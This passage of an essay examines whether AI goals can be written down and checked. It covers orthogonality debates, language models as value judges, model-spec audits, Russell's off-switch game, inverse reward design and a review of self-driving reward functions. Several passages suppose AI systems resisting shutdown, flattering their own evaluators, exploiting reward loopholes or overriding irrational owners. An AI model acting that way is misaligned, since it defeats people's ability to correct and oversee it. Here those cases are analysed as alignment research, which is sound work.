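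Müller and Cannon do not think that using "intelligence" in a single sense would rescue the argument. A generally intelligent machine could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do. An adult playing chess with a young child, for example, may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. A purely instrumental chess program considers only the game, so it threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about the world outside the game and realise, for instance, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could realise this would not also realise that some things matter more than winning.

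Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program, AlphaGo+++. In the usual stories of AI risk, the program can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances, but it cannot think that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They find this distinction arbitrary.

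Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the goal determines the line. A superintelligent machine could consider all of these thoughts, but it would accept only those it judged to be true. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then killing all humans has no negative utility when the number of wins stays the same, and more intelligence would not lead the machine to believe otherwise.

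Reflection would not necessarily change the goal either. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser that considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would lead to, which usually favours keeping the old goal. He describes an exception in which a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it meets unless the maximiser adopts the new goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser adopts the new goal because that would result in more paperclips.

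Häggström argues that reflection would lead every superintelligence to morality only if objective moral truths exist, a sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would make it act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but cannot rule it out. He also admits that his own argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable goal such as making paperclips, which is part of what he is defending. Even if every superintelligence did act on the true morality, people might not be safe. If that morality were to maximise pleasure, the machine would have reason to replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

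Designers of readable goals don't need to settle most of this dispute. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and a planner that searches under a hand-written utility function is instrumental in their sense. The designers could add a procedure for reflecting on the goal and revising it. But if the machine may replace U with something it considers better, people who have read U no longer know what the machine will pursue. It might correct an omission, but it could also drop a term that the designers had got right.

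### Goals that a machine has to work out

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen reaches a similar hope by considering how hard it is to write goals. He points out that even "maximise paperclips" leaves a great deal open. The programmers would have to decide whether to count staples, clips only 20 nanometres long, or clips that could never hold any paper because the machine has turned all the paper into more clips. If a paperclip must have a reasonable chance of being useful, the maximiser becomes much less threatening. Programmers cannot settle every such question beforehand, so Petersen concludes that a machine with a complex goal must learn the details for itself.

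Petersen proposes that a machine can learn a final goal through coherence. It can make a vague goal more precise by looking for the version that best fits its beliefs, plans and other aims, all of which are open to revision. The proposal responds to the problem that learning requires a standard of success, and whatever standard the machine used to judge its final goal would seem to be its real final goal.

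He then argues that coherence leads towards ethics. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves, which he illustrates with the philosopher Sharon Street's character Hortense. Hortense does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes, and may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks she resembles two people at war more than one person with odd tastes.

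For software that can copy itself, the line between a future self and a descendant is also blurred. Petersen extends this back to the machine's designers, who gave it its purpose and whose own purposes are connected with other people's. A machine working out what its goal is would therefore take all these purposes into account, and would see that people want paperclips they can use. Petersen regards this kind of reasoning over everyone's goals as close to ethical reasoning.

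The step back to the designers is the weakest. A machine can use its designers' purposes as evidence about why it exists without adopting them, just as people do with natural selection. Coherence alone also does not rule out terrible goals. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. His summary of the argument contains six claims. If they were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 82% for all six to have a 30% chance of being true, so even his modest estimate requires fair confidence in every claim.

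Petersen also allows for an exception. If designers defined a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and a machine became superintelligent with no goal except to make as many of these as possible, he writes that "we would still be in serious trouble". That goal is readable. The more completely designers write a goal down, the less the machine has to work out, and the less reason Petersen's argument gives to expect that it will fill in what they omitted.

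### Asking a language model what is good

In October 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that language models should make people more optimistic about specifying values. He accepted that MIRI's researchers had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. His claim was about a different task: producing an explicit function that designers can use to judge how good any outcome is.

Barnett's distinction depends on whether people can access an AI's knowledge of human values. An AI might understand those values and still be no use to its designers, because it could lie about what it knows or stay silent. Designers can read the verdicts of a legible function, so they could in principle connect it to a machine that maximises whatever the function scores highly. Barnett thought GPT-4 was already close to providing such a function in text, with judgement approaching that of an average person.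 He expected later models that also handle images and other data to be adequate, and did not expect near-future AIs to fail badly at filling a cauldron.

He separates specifying a good function from getting an AI to pursue it. He thinks MIRI's researchers presented both as hard, and that the first has turned out easier than they suggested. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He thinks the complexity of value shows only that an AI should learn values rather than have programmers write them out from scratch. He therefore accepts most of the argument against hand-written goals, but offers designers another way to obtain a goal.

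Yudkowsky replied by distinguishing what a machine can predict from what its goals are, a distinction he later put at the top of his Outcome Pump essay. Being able to predict moral judgements does not give a model the goal of acting on them. Barnett answered that he had never claimed otherwise, and that Yudkowsky had missed his point about an explicit function.

Another participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences without sharing them. Nobody in the exchange had a test that would settle this, which weakens confident claims on either side. Barnett's proposal doesn't depend on the answer, because designers could use the model's verdicts as a goal for a separate planner even if the model had no preferences.

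### Phoning a friend

A commenter summarized the dispute in a way that Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate. In this summary, Yudkowsky says that human values are a small, complicated target that an AI is unlikely to hit by chance. Barnett answers that a very short message now points to the target, namely "call GPT and ask it what's good."

A critic objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short message, and that nobody thinks it solves the problem. Phoning a moral philosopher would not solve it either. The critic wanted to know how designers would use the answers to make a powerful machine safe.

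Defenders of Barnett's view pointed out that a stranger on the telephone knows little about the decision, cannot absorb all the relevant facts and thinks much more slowly than the machine. A language model built into the machine could use the machine's knowledge and evaluate every step of a plan. This is an advantage, but the model still evaluates the plan as the machine represents it. If that representation leaves out the neighbour's flooded cellar, the model may approve the plan because, like the stranger, it has no information about the flooding.

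Nate Soares argued that knowing to call an ambulance if Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre does not show that a model has identified concepts that remain good when a powerful machine optimises for them. Barnett asked him to name something people could do that models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on data up to 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next models to come up with the idea of a goal that refers indirectly to what people want, but he called this only a tangential test of the ability he had in mind.

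Barnett and Soares disagree partly about how good an AI's judgement needs to be. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to ask for better judgement than people have. Soares replies that matching people is not enough, because they cannot directly supply a goal in the right form for a superintelligence either.

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters how the model is used. Suppose a planner can choose from a million plans, and a language model judges 99.9% of them as people would. Of the 1,000 it gets wrong, ten are terrible plans that it scores above every good one. Designers who check the model on 1,000 random plans will find about one mistake, and have only a 1% chance of seeing any of the ten. A planner that searches all million plans for the highest score will choose one of the ten every time.

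The same model would do better as a veto, where the planner searches under a separate written goal and the model only approves or rejects its best plan. If the model misses one terrible plan in 1,000, it will almost certainly reject the first one it sees. But if the planner keeps offering its next choice after each rejection, and the written goal ranks 1,000 terrible plans above the first acceptable one, there is a 63% chance that the model will let at least one through, assuming its mistakes are independent. A model with the judgement of an average person is therefore much more useful for catching an occasional bad plan than for guiding a search, and it helps most when the written goal is already fairly good.

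### One readable line

Barnett's proposal could give a machine a very short utility function:

U(outcome) = the score from 0 to 100 that model M gives to a description of the outcome

Anyone can read this line, but almost everything that determines the machine's behaviour is in M. Two machines with the same line could pursue different goals if their models differed, and updating M would change the goal without changing the line. The designers would also have to specify who writes the descriptions, since a planner that writes its own could raise its score with flattering descriptions.

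One participant in the debate argued that neural networks are not black boxes, since developers can read and change every number inside them. Another replied that access to the numbers is not the same as understanding how they produce an answer. The second point is the important one for inspecting a goal, because a person can see every weight in M and still not know which outcome it would score highest.

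Questioning M has advantages over reading code. For example, a vacuum cleaner's owner who knows no programming could ask whether it would be good for the machine to empty its bin onto the floor. But each answer covers only the outcome described, and someone has to think of the question or run a search that produces it. A reader of "grams of dust collected" can see immediately that the goal ignores electricity in every possible outcome, which is the kind of general fact that no number of answers from M would establish.

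Barnett's legible function is therefore not a readable goal. A designer could recover some readability by having a language model write the goal as code, but the code could omit things, as any other written goal can.

### Specifications in ordinary language

AI companies already combine readable text with a network that interprets it. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its models and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, both long documents that describe how the models should behave. The companies use these documents in training, so the text influences the network but does not become a utility function that guides its search. The documents therefore provide a practical case for examining whether a capable AI supplies what a text omits.

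In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for places where such specifications contradict themselves or give too little guidance. They generated more than 300,000 user requests that force a trade-off between values. A request could do this if, for example, an honest answer would be unkind. They compared the behavior of leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

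The models set different priorities, and Zhang and colleagues found thousands of direct contradictions or ambiguities in the specifications. A model has to fill such gaps because it must respond even when two principles conflict. But the differences between models suggest that systems that understand language do not all fill them in the same way. Some of the variation may come from differences between the companies' specifications and training. The requests were also difficult by design, so the numbers do not measure how often ordinary users run into such conflicts.

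The text can at least be checked systematically. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* describes an audit that breaks Anthropic's document into 205 testable requirements and OpenAI's into 197, then tests models in long conversations designed to make them violate those requirements. It treats how well models hold to their specifications under such pressure as an open question. A published document gives outsiders something precise to test against, but they still need to run the tests to find out how a model behaves.

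GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives an example of how much a model's behaviour can depend on something outside the published text. In July 2025, an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, led xAI's Grok to make frequent antisemitic comments. The risk framework that xAI published the following month described no measures to prevent such changes. Changing the prompt does not alter the network's weights, so Grok presumably knew as much as before about what people find hateful, but the new instructions changed how it used that knowledge.

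Grok and the models that Zhang and colleagues compared are all trained systems. These cases can show that an AI can understand what people want without acting on it, but they do not test a planner that searches under a hand-written utility function. Such a planner would have no trained habit of interpreting its goal charitably, and anything missing from the utility function would stay missing unless the designers had written in some reason to consult people about it.

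## Goals that refer to what people want instead of listing it

Stuart Russell proposes giving the machine a goal that includes a reason to consult people. Designers would tell it to serve people's values, whatever those are, and to learn about them from people, rather than give it a list of those values. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out three principles for this. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

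### A machine that is unsure of its goal

Russell and his colleagues model this as an assistance game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The robot starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences and updates the probabilities as it watches the person act.

One result is that such a robot never loses, by its own standard, from letting the person switch it off. Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to rearrange the kitchen. It assigns a 60% chance to the owner valuing the change at +10 and a 40% chance to the owner valuing it at −10. Doing nothing is worth 0.

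- If it goes ahead at once, it can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- If it announces the plan and leaves the off switch within reach, an owner who knows what they want will stop only the unwanted change, so it can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The broom gained by stopping people from switching it off, but this robot has an incentive to let them, because their attempt is evidence about what it is trying to maximise. The incentive lasts only while the robot has something to learn. Russell points out that if no further evidence could arrive, the robot could maximise the average of the possible preferences, which is a fixed goal.

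Russell's slides for a talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), show that people may also change how they act when a robot is learning from them. In his example, a woman values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents. She first makes two staples ($1.02), two paperclips ($0.98) or one of each ($1.00). The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. If she makes two staples, the robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, worth $46.92 in total with hers. If she makes one of each, it infers that she has almost no preference and makes 50 of each, worth $51.00 in total with hers. A woman who didn't know that the robot was learning from her would make two staples to gain two cents and end up $4.08 worse off.

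### Idealised wishes

Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity. The EA Forum entry *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Another EA Forum entry summarises Bostrom's related principle that people should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than theirs.

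*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should act on what humankind would want in this sense, meaning what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, as far as those wishes agree. According to LessWrong's entry on the proposal, designers would use the result to generate the AI's utility function. Bostrom counts the proposal among the candidates for a first-best solution, but warns in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014) that it may be very difficult to implement.

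### Reading a reward function as evidence

Inverse reward design is a much more modest method that engineers can already run on small problems. It treats a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted. In the main example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects lawns and dirt paths, but the robot later comes across lava, which she never considered.

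The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour, by their own true standards, in the situations they had in mind. People interpret speech similarly. Someone told that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all are, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all".

Let U be the written reward, V a candidate for the true one, and M the situations the designer had in mind. In a slightly simplified form, the probability of each candidate is

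P(V given U and M) ∝ P(V) × exp(β × V(the plan that U produces in M)) ÷ Z(V)

P(V) is the probability of the candidate before anyone reads U. The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(V) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written, so giving every plan a high score doesn't make a candidate more probable. One of the paper's approximations amounts to the robot working out what U would make it do in M, then treating that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times.

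Some invented numbers show what the formula does. On the map Alice has in mind, the robot can cross a lawn of 6 grass squares or go round on 10 dirt squares. She writes −1 for each dirt square and −3 for each grass square, so the lawn scores −18, the path scores −10, and the robot takes the path. Let β be 1, and suppose she could have written only two rewards, one leading to each route. If a grass square really costs her 3, the chance that she writes the reward leading to the path is

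e⁻¹⁰ ÷ (e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹⁸) = 99.97%

If her true penalty for a grass square were only 1, the lawn would be the better route and the chance would fall to 1.8%. Her reward is therefore strong evidence that she wants the robot off the grass.

What she wrote gives no evidence about lava. No route on her map touches lava, so every possible weight for lava gives the same result in the formula, and the robot's probabilities for those weights stay as they were before she wrote anything. Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities for lava weights of −100, 0 and +100 per square. On a new map, it can go straight to the target over 4 dirt squares and 2 lava squares, or go around over 10 dirt squares.

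| Possible true weight for lava | Straight across | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| +100 | 196 | −10 |
| 0 | −4 | −10 |
| −100 | −204 | −10 |
| Average of the three | −4 | −10 |
| Worst of the three | −204 | −10 |

A robot that took Alice's reward literally, with no penalty for lava, would drive straight across. So would a robot that maximised the average, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Knowing that it is uncertain does not help the robot unless it also plans cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a sample of candidates from the formula and choose the plan whose worst score across the sample is highest:

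chosen plan = the plan that maximises (the minimum of V(plan) over the sampled candidates V)

This makes the robot avoid the lava, but the paper acknowledges that the robot would also avoid a pot of gold that Alice had forgotten to mention. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will make better use of the uncertainty.

Cautious planning also needs a reference point. In the table, every candidate gives dirt the same value, so the way round has the same score under all of them. If the candidates differed on everything, the choice of plan could depend on the arbitrary zero point of each candidate's scale. The researchers tried three reference points, and the most successful was the robot's typical behaviour on the training map, though they expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

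### Tests in Lavaland and with people

The main experiments took place in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. The researchers counted how many runs ended up on lava.

In the simplest version, the robot could detect lava, but its reward had never been used on terrain that contained any. Another version imitated a reward that an agent can game. Two sensors gave the same reading for every square in training, but in the test one classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. A robot that took its reward literally could head for the lava if the reward relied on the first sensor, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors classified as one. In the hardest versions, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers for each square.

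Robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took their reward function literally. Both did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target before planning began. These experiments are good evidence that the inference and the caution work together when the assumptions hold, but they provide no evidence about how real designers err, because the researchers set the faulty rewards themselves or drew them at random.

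Designers often fix a reward in one situation and break it in another. In the method from *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), they write a separate reward for each situation, and each one is treated as evidence about a common true reward. Thirty online participants set rewards for a grid world, and 60 set them for a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a person and a vase. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the situations. It also produced plans whose true reward was closer to that of the best possible plan, with a 69.8% smaller gap in situations not used for the design.

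In the grid world, the researchers also treated the single reward that participants had written for all the situations as evidence of the intended goal instead of as the goal itself. That alone improved the results, though using a separate reward for each situation still worked better. However, the researchers showed participants the path the robot was supposed to take, so participants had to turn a known preference into numbers, which is easier than working out what they want.

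### Showing designers the case they forgot

Inverse reward design can tell a robot that Alice's reward is no guide to lava, but Alice may not find out until the robot meets some. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, move this discovery to the design stage. The computer looks through a large set of simulated situations for the one in which the designer's answer would be most informative, and the designer then revises the reward to handle it. For each situation, the computer calculates

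information gained = uncertainty about V now − expected uncertainty about V after the designer's answer

In the lava example, the weight is equally likely to be −100, 0 or +100, which amounts to 1.58 bits of uncertainty. Another map without lava would not reduce it. On a map with a shortcut across lava, a designer who made no mistakes would reveal whether the robot should take the shortcut. If the true weight is −100, no uncertainty remains. Otherwise the weight could still be 0 or +100, which leaves 1 bit. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.67 bits, so the expected gain is 0.92 bits, and the computer shows Alice the map with lava.

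He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. With simulated designers, the method found better rewards than picking situations at random or picking the most crowded ones. One of its choices was a fairly empty road with two other cars, which few engineers would have picked as a hard case, but where the current reward made the car crash.

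The researchers then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to write rewards over four rounds. They checked the results for seven faults, including collisions, leaving the road and uncomfortable braking. Rewards written with the method's help led to the fewest faults on average. Some of the cases that the experts rated worst, such as a car narrowly missing another, had none of the seven faults. Those cases would have passed a list of written tests, but the experts saw at once that something was wrong.

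These results are encouraging, but they come from a small study of people who worked alongside the researchers, and it covered only one simplified driving task. The simulator also limits what the method can find. The method could choose among about 274,000 arrangements of cars and cones, but none included a pedestrian or ice.

### Misspecification one level up

With all these methods, designers no longer have to list every value, but they still have to specify by hand what counts as evidence of a preference, whose preferences count, and how people make mistakes. An error in any of these can misdirect the machine as badly as an error in a list of values.

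A machine whose goal refers to what people want can misread the evidence of what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product and concludes that they like it. A machine that infers preferences this way could gain by changing them, as click-maximising software can. Russell lists this incentive among the unsolved practical problems of his own approach.

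The basic assistance game avoids the question of whose preferences count, because it contains only one person. With more people, someone has to decide how to treat sadistic preferences or the wish to be richer than one's neighbours, and how to compare the strength of different people's wishes. Yudkowsky suggests that a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might be outweighed by a strong and clear preference held by 10%. This rule may be sensible, but it is about political power, and people could reasonably object to it as they could to a term in a utility function.

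The rule for mistakes matters even in the off-switch example. Suppose the owner wrongly presses the switch, or wrongly leaves it alone, with probability e. Leaving the decision to the owner is then worth 6 − 10e. At an error rate of 40%, this equals the 2 points the robot expects from going ahead at once, and above 40% the robot does better by ignoring the owner. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude more generally that a robot that served people's preferences as well as possible would take control away from an irrational person. Whether the robot defers therefore depends on the error rate its designers supply, or on their rule for estimating it.

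### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the machine cannot learn that number from people's behaviour alone, however long it watches. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function contains what the person wants. The planner, which contains all the person's biases and errors, turns those wants into actions, and an observer sees only the actions.

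Suppose Sam could go running every evening but always watches television. Each of these pairs predicts that behaviour perfectly:

| What Sam wants | How Sam chooses |
|---|---|
| Television (1), not running (0) | Always takes the best option |
| Running (1), not television (0) | Always takes the worst option |
| Neither (0 and 0) | Turns on the television whatever Sam wants |

A helpful machine should find Sam a good film if the top row is right, and hide the remote control if the middle row is. Observing Sam on more evenings would not show which row is right, because all three predict the same behaviour every evening. Asking Sam would not settle it without a further assumption, because an answer is also behaviour. "I wish I ran more" could be sincere or just polite.

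A person's behaviour cannot rule out any reward function, because for every reward function there is a planner that ignores it and outputs exactly what the person does.

According to the paper, preferring simpler explanations doesn't help a machine rule out the middle row, which most people would call absurd. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. The top and bottom rows consist of that information and a line or two of code, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. The middle row reverses both the wants and the method of choosing in the top row, which adds almost nothing to the length. Sam's friends would give a more realistic account, in which Sam would like to be fit but gives in to comfort after work. That account has to include how strong this weakness is and when it appears, so it is probably longer than any of the three, and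 a machine that preferred short explanations would tend to reject it.

The formula for inverse reward design has the same problem. If β and V both change sign, the minus signs cancel and every probability in the example stays the same. The formula therefore can't distinguish a designer who is good at writing rewards for what she wants from one who is equally bad at it and wants the opposite. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by making β positive, but no reward that Alice could write would confirm that choice.

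Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative because they define what counts as acting rationally or as a plausible thing to want. The theorem shows that designers need some of these assumptions, but it doesn't show that they need many. "Designers usually try to get what they want" is one short assumption that few people would dispute, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of assumptions will let a machine learn the rest from data.

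A good set would probably not be tiny. In experiments on anchoring, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To correct for this, a machine would need the size of the effect. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in another, people gave different answers about which choice between gambles was rational. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are complex, and this evidence supports the conjecture without proving it.

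They also describe one solution, which is to look inside the person. Alice, now a poker player, has a strong hand and calls Bob's confident bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. She makes the same call in both cases, even though she wants opposite outcomes. If Alice were a program, its code could show whether it estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided that the variables meant what their names suggest. Nobody can yet read a human brain this way, so the machine's designers have to write down their assumptions about people instead.

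### Whether a short rule is easy to check

A goal that refers to what people want may leave much less to specify than a list of what they want, because a rule for learning values can be far shorter than the values themselves. The formula for inverse reward design fits on one line, and it would be no longer if people cared about a thousand kinds of terrain. This is the best reply to the objection that such goals only move misspecification up a level, and it largely answers the argument from the complexity of value. An omission also matters less if the machine treats it as an open question and keeps learning.

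But a short text can be very hard to check, as with Arbital's program that re-runs evolution to find human values. A reader needs to know what goal a learning rule will produce, and that depends on the data as well as the text.

Inverse reward design does fairly well on this test in simple cases. A reader can find real faults in β, the starting probabilities, the list of features and the situations the designer had in mind. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that represents terrain by the red, green and blue values of its colour. No weighted sum of those three numbers is likely to match what Alice wants, so the true reward is not among the candidates and no amount of evidence will lead the robot to it. When the features have names, the result is readable as well. A line reading "lava: anywhere from −100 to +100" is a better warning than Alice's original reward, which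 contained no useful information about lava. In the version with 50 unnamed numbers per square, the robot could still avoid lava, but a reader could not find a line for it.

Coherent extrapolated volition does much worse. It can be described in one sentence of English, but Yudkowsky thinks that writing the procedure as an ordinary program would be hopeless and that a generally intelligent AI would have to learn it. He also warns that calling a procedure by this name doesn't show that it extrapolates anyone's wishes, since someone could give the name to one that imagines a person replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. The output would be hard to check too. Yudkowsky allows that people's extrapolated wishes may be incomprehensible to their present selves, so people could not easily tell a correct result from a bug. As safeguards, he proposes that the AI should need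 much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and should stop or call a programmer when people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate.

Writing the procedure out exactly would not remove this difficulty. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Paul Christiano gave what he believed was the first precise specification of a goal that is "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. Although he had written every part of the goal himself, he claimed nothing stronger about its consequences, and he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

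## What experts miss and find when they examine a written reward function

Christiano's goal is hard to check because nobody can run the procedure it describes. Engineers who train robots and self-driving cars write much shorter goals, often a sum of three to five terms. Several research groups have studied how well experts judge these shorter goals.

### Eight checks on self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars, most of them from leading conferences and journals in robotics and machine learning. They examined ten in detail and developed eight checks for reward functions. A reward function that fails a check either has a definite fault or deserves a closer look.

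| What a good reward function should do | Failure means | Result in the driving research |
|---|---|---|
| Reward results, not a way of driving | Fault | 13 of 19 rewarded a way of driving, and 2 more arguably did |
| Rank outcomes as nearly everyone would | Fault | 7 of 9 failed |
| Allow no more risk than people accept | Fault | All 9 failed |
| Leave no loophole for trained cars to exploit | Fault | One mild case, in a racing game |
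| Cover every outcome people care about | Warning | No count |
| Count nothing twice | Warning | No count |
| Stay fixed while designers improve the car's learning | Warning | All 8 teams that described their process had tuned it by trial and error |
| Come with a full description of the task | Warning | 9 of 10 papers failed |

Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined fully described the reward function, the length of a time step, the conditions that end a drive and the weight of later rewards. For the other nine, they had to ask the papers' authors for the missing details. Even a goal written in plain arithmetic can be unavailable to outsiders who want to check it.

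Designers reward a way of driving because the results they want, such as arriving safely, come too rarely for an untrained system to learn from. These extra rewards are called shaping. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely used it. Between them, the papers gave points for overtaking or keeping away from other vehicles, and took points away for changing lanes or leaving the middle of the lane. These are sensible habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Some methods of shaping provably leave the best plan unchanged, but none of the eight papers discussed such a guarantee.

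Knox and colleagues checked how reward functions for driving rank a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination against a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine functions that allowed the comparison scored the crash higher.

One of the seven reward functions came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gave 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for a collision that destroyed the car, so one metre of progress offset the penalty for 50,000 such collisions. It also included small terms for gaining speed and for straying onto the pavement or into the other lane. Knox and colleagues calculated that, on a one-kilometre route, crashing halfway would score 501 and staying parked would score 0.

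A full trip scored 1,003, so a car that could drive safely would still score higher by arriving than by crashing. The error matters when the car cannot drive safely and should stay where it is. One of the other six functions was written for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it shouldn't be judged by real-road standards.

### How many crashes a penalty allows

Few real trips involve a choice between a certain crash and no trip at all, so a more useful test is to find how often a car can crash before its average score falls below that of a parked car.

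Let p be the share of trips that succeed, and suppose that every other trip ends in a crash halfway. Driving and staying parked are equally good under the function when

score for staying parked = p × score for success + (1 − p) × score for a crash

Solving for p gives the indifference point:

p = (parked − crash) ÷ (success − crash)

At that point the car completes p ÷ (1 − p) trips for every crash. The crashed trip adds another half, so

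km per crash = (p ÷ (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

In an invented example, a designer gives a car 1 point per kilometre on a 10 km trip, 10 points for arriving and −100 for a collision. A successful trip scores 20, a crash halfway scores 5 − 100 = −95, and staying parked scores 0. Driving and staying parked have the same expected score when the chance of success is 95 ÷ 115, or about 0.826, which means 4.75 successful trips per crash. The car therefore scores higher on average by driving than by staying parked as long as it crashes less than once every 52.5 km.

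| Penalty for a collision | Score for a crash halfway | Distance per crash at which driving ties with staying parked |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | None, because even a certain crash beats staying parked |
| 100 | −95 | 52.5 km |
| 10,000 | −9,995 | 5,002.5 km |
| 999,995 | −999,990 | 500,000 km |

If a car's reward is 1 per kilometre and the designer wants at least 500,000 km between crashes, a crash penalty of 100 has to be made almost 10,000 times as large, or about as much as the car earns on 50,000 successful trips. This is easy to calculate but hard to see by looking at the weights, because 100 looks severe beside 1.

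One of the two published functions that ranked the parked car above the crash was for crossing road junctions. It gave 1 point for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assumed that a left turn covers about 20 metres and takes 4 seconds, and that a car that never sets off waits out the 20-second time limit. On those assumptions, success scores 0.8, a crash −10.1 and waiting −1. Trying the turn therefore scores better on average than waiting if the chance of success is above 0.835, which allows about one crash for every five successful crossings, or one every 110 metres.

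Under the most cautious of the nine functions, a car could crash every 1.02 km and still score as well as a parked car. That is 2,000 times the crash rate Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Their estimate was a rough one, made by multiplying that age group's usual crash rate by 37.

These figures depend on assumed speeds and distances, but an error by a factor of 100 would not close the gap. For the most cautious function, the appendix gives a crash score of −515.71, which mistakenly omits the car's speed. Including the speed, as the published reward function requires, gives about −2,342, which does lead to the figure of 1.02 km.

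### Why experts set the penalties so low

The designers of these functions surely didn't think that a wrecked car mattered less than a metre of road. Knox and colleagues consider a better explanation, that the penalty for crashing was set low to keep the car driving while it learned. A learning algorithm crashes constantly at first, so if the penalty is realistic, its best policy at that stage may be to leave the car parked, and it may then never improve.

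They reply that designers can start with a car that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. Both approaches keep a separate, fixed statement of what the designers want. The published functions mixed that statement with training aids, so a reader could not tell whether a low penalty reflected the designers' values or was there to help the car learn.

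A planner that searches directly under a readable goal does not need the training aid. Its designers could set the penalty at its true value from the start, although they would still have to decide what that value is. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, which would put damage, fuel and passengers' time in the same unit. Governments already put a money value on small risks of death. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million for each death prevented, a figure that readers could dispute but would understand.

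The review is strong evidence that reading a goal gives some information about whether it conflicts with people's values. Knox and colleagues needed only the text of the reward functions, the length and speed of a trip, the time limit and the common opinion that a parked car is better than a wrecked one. But specialists had written these functions and other specialists had accepted the papers, so being able to read the text had not been enough, and someone also had to choose two outcomes and work out their scores.

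### Thirty people and four numbers

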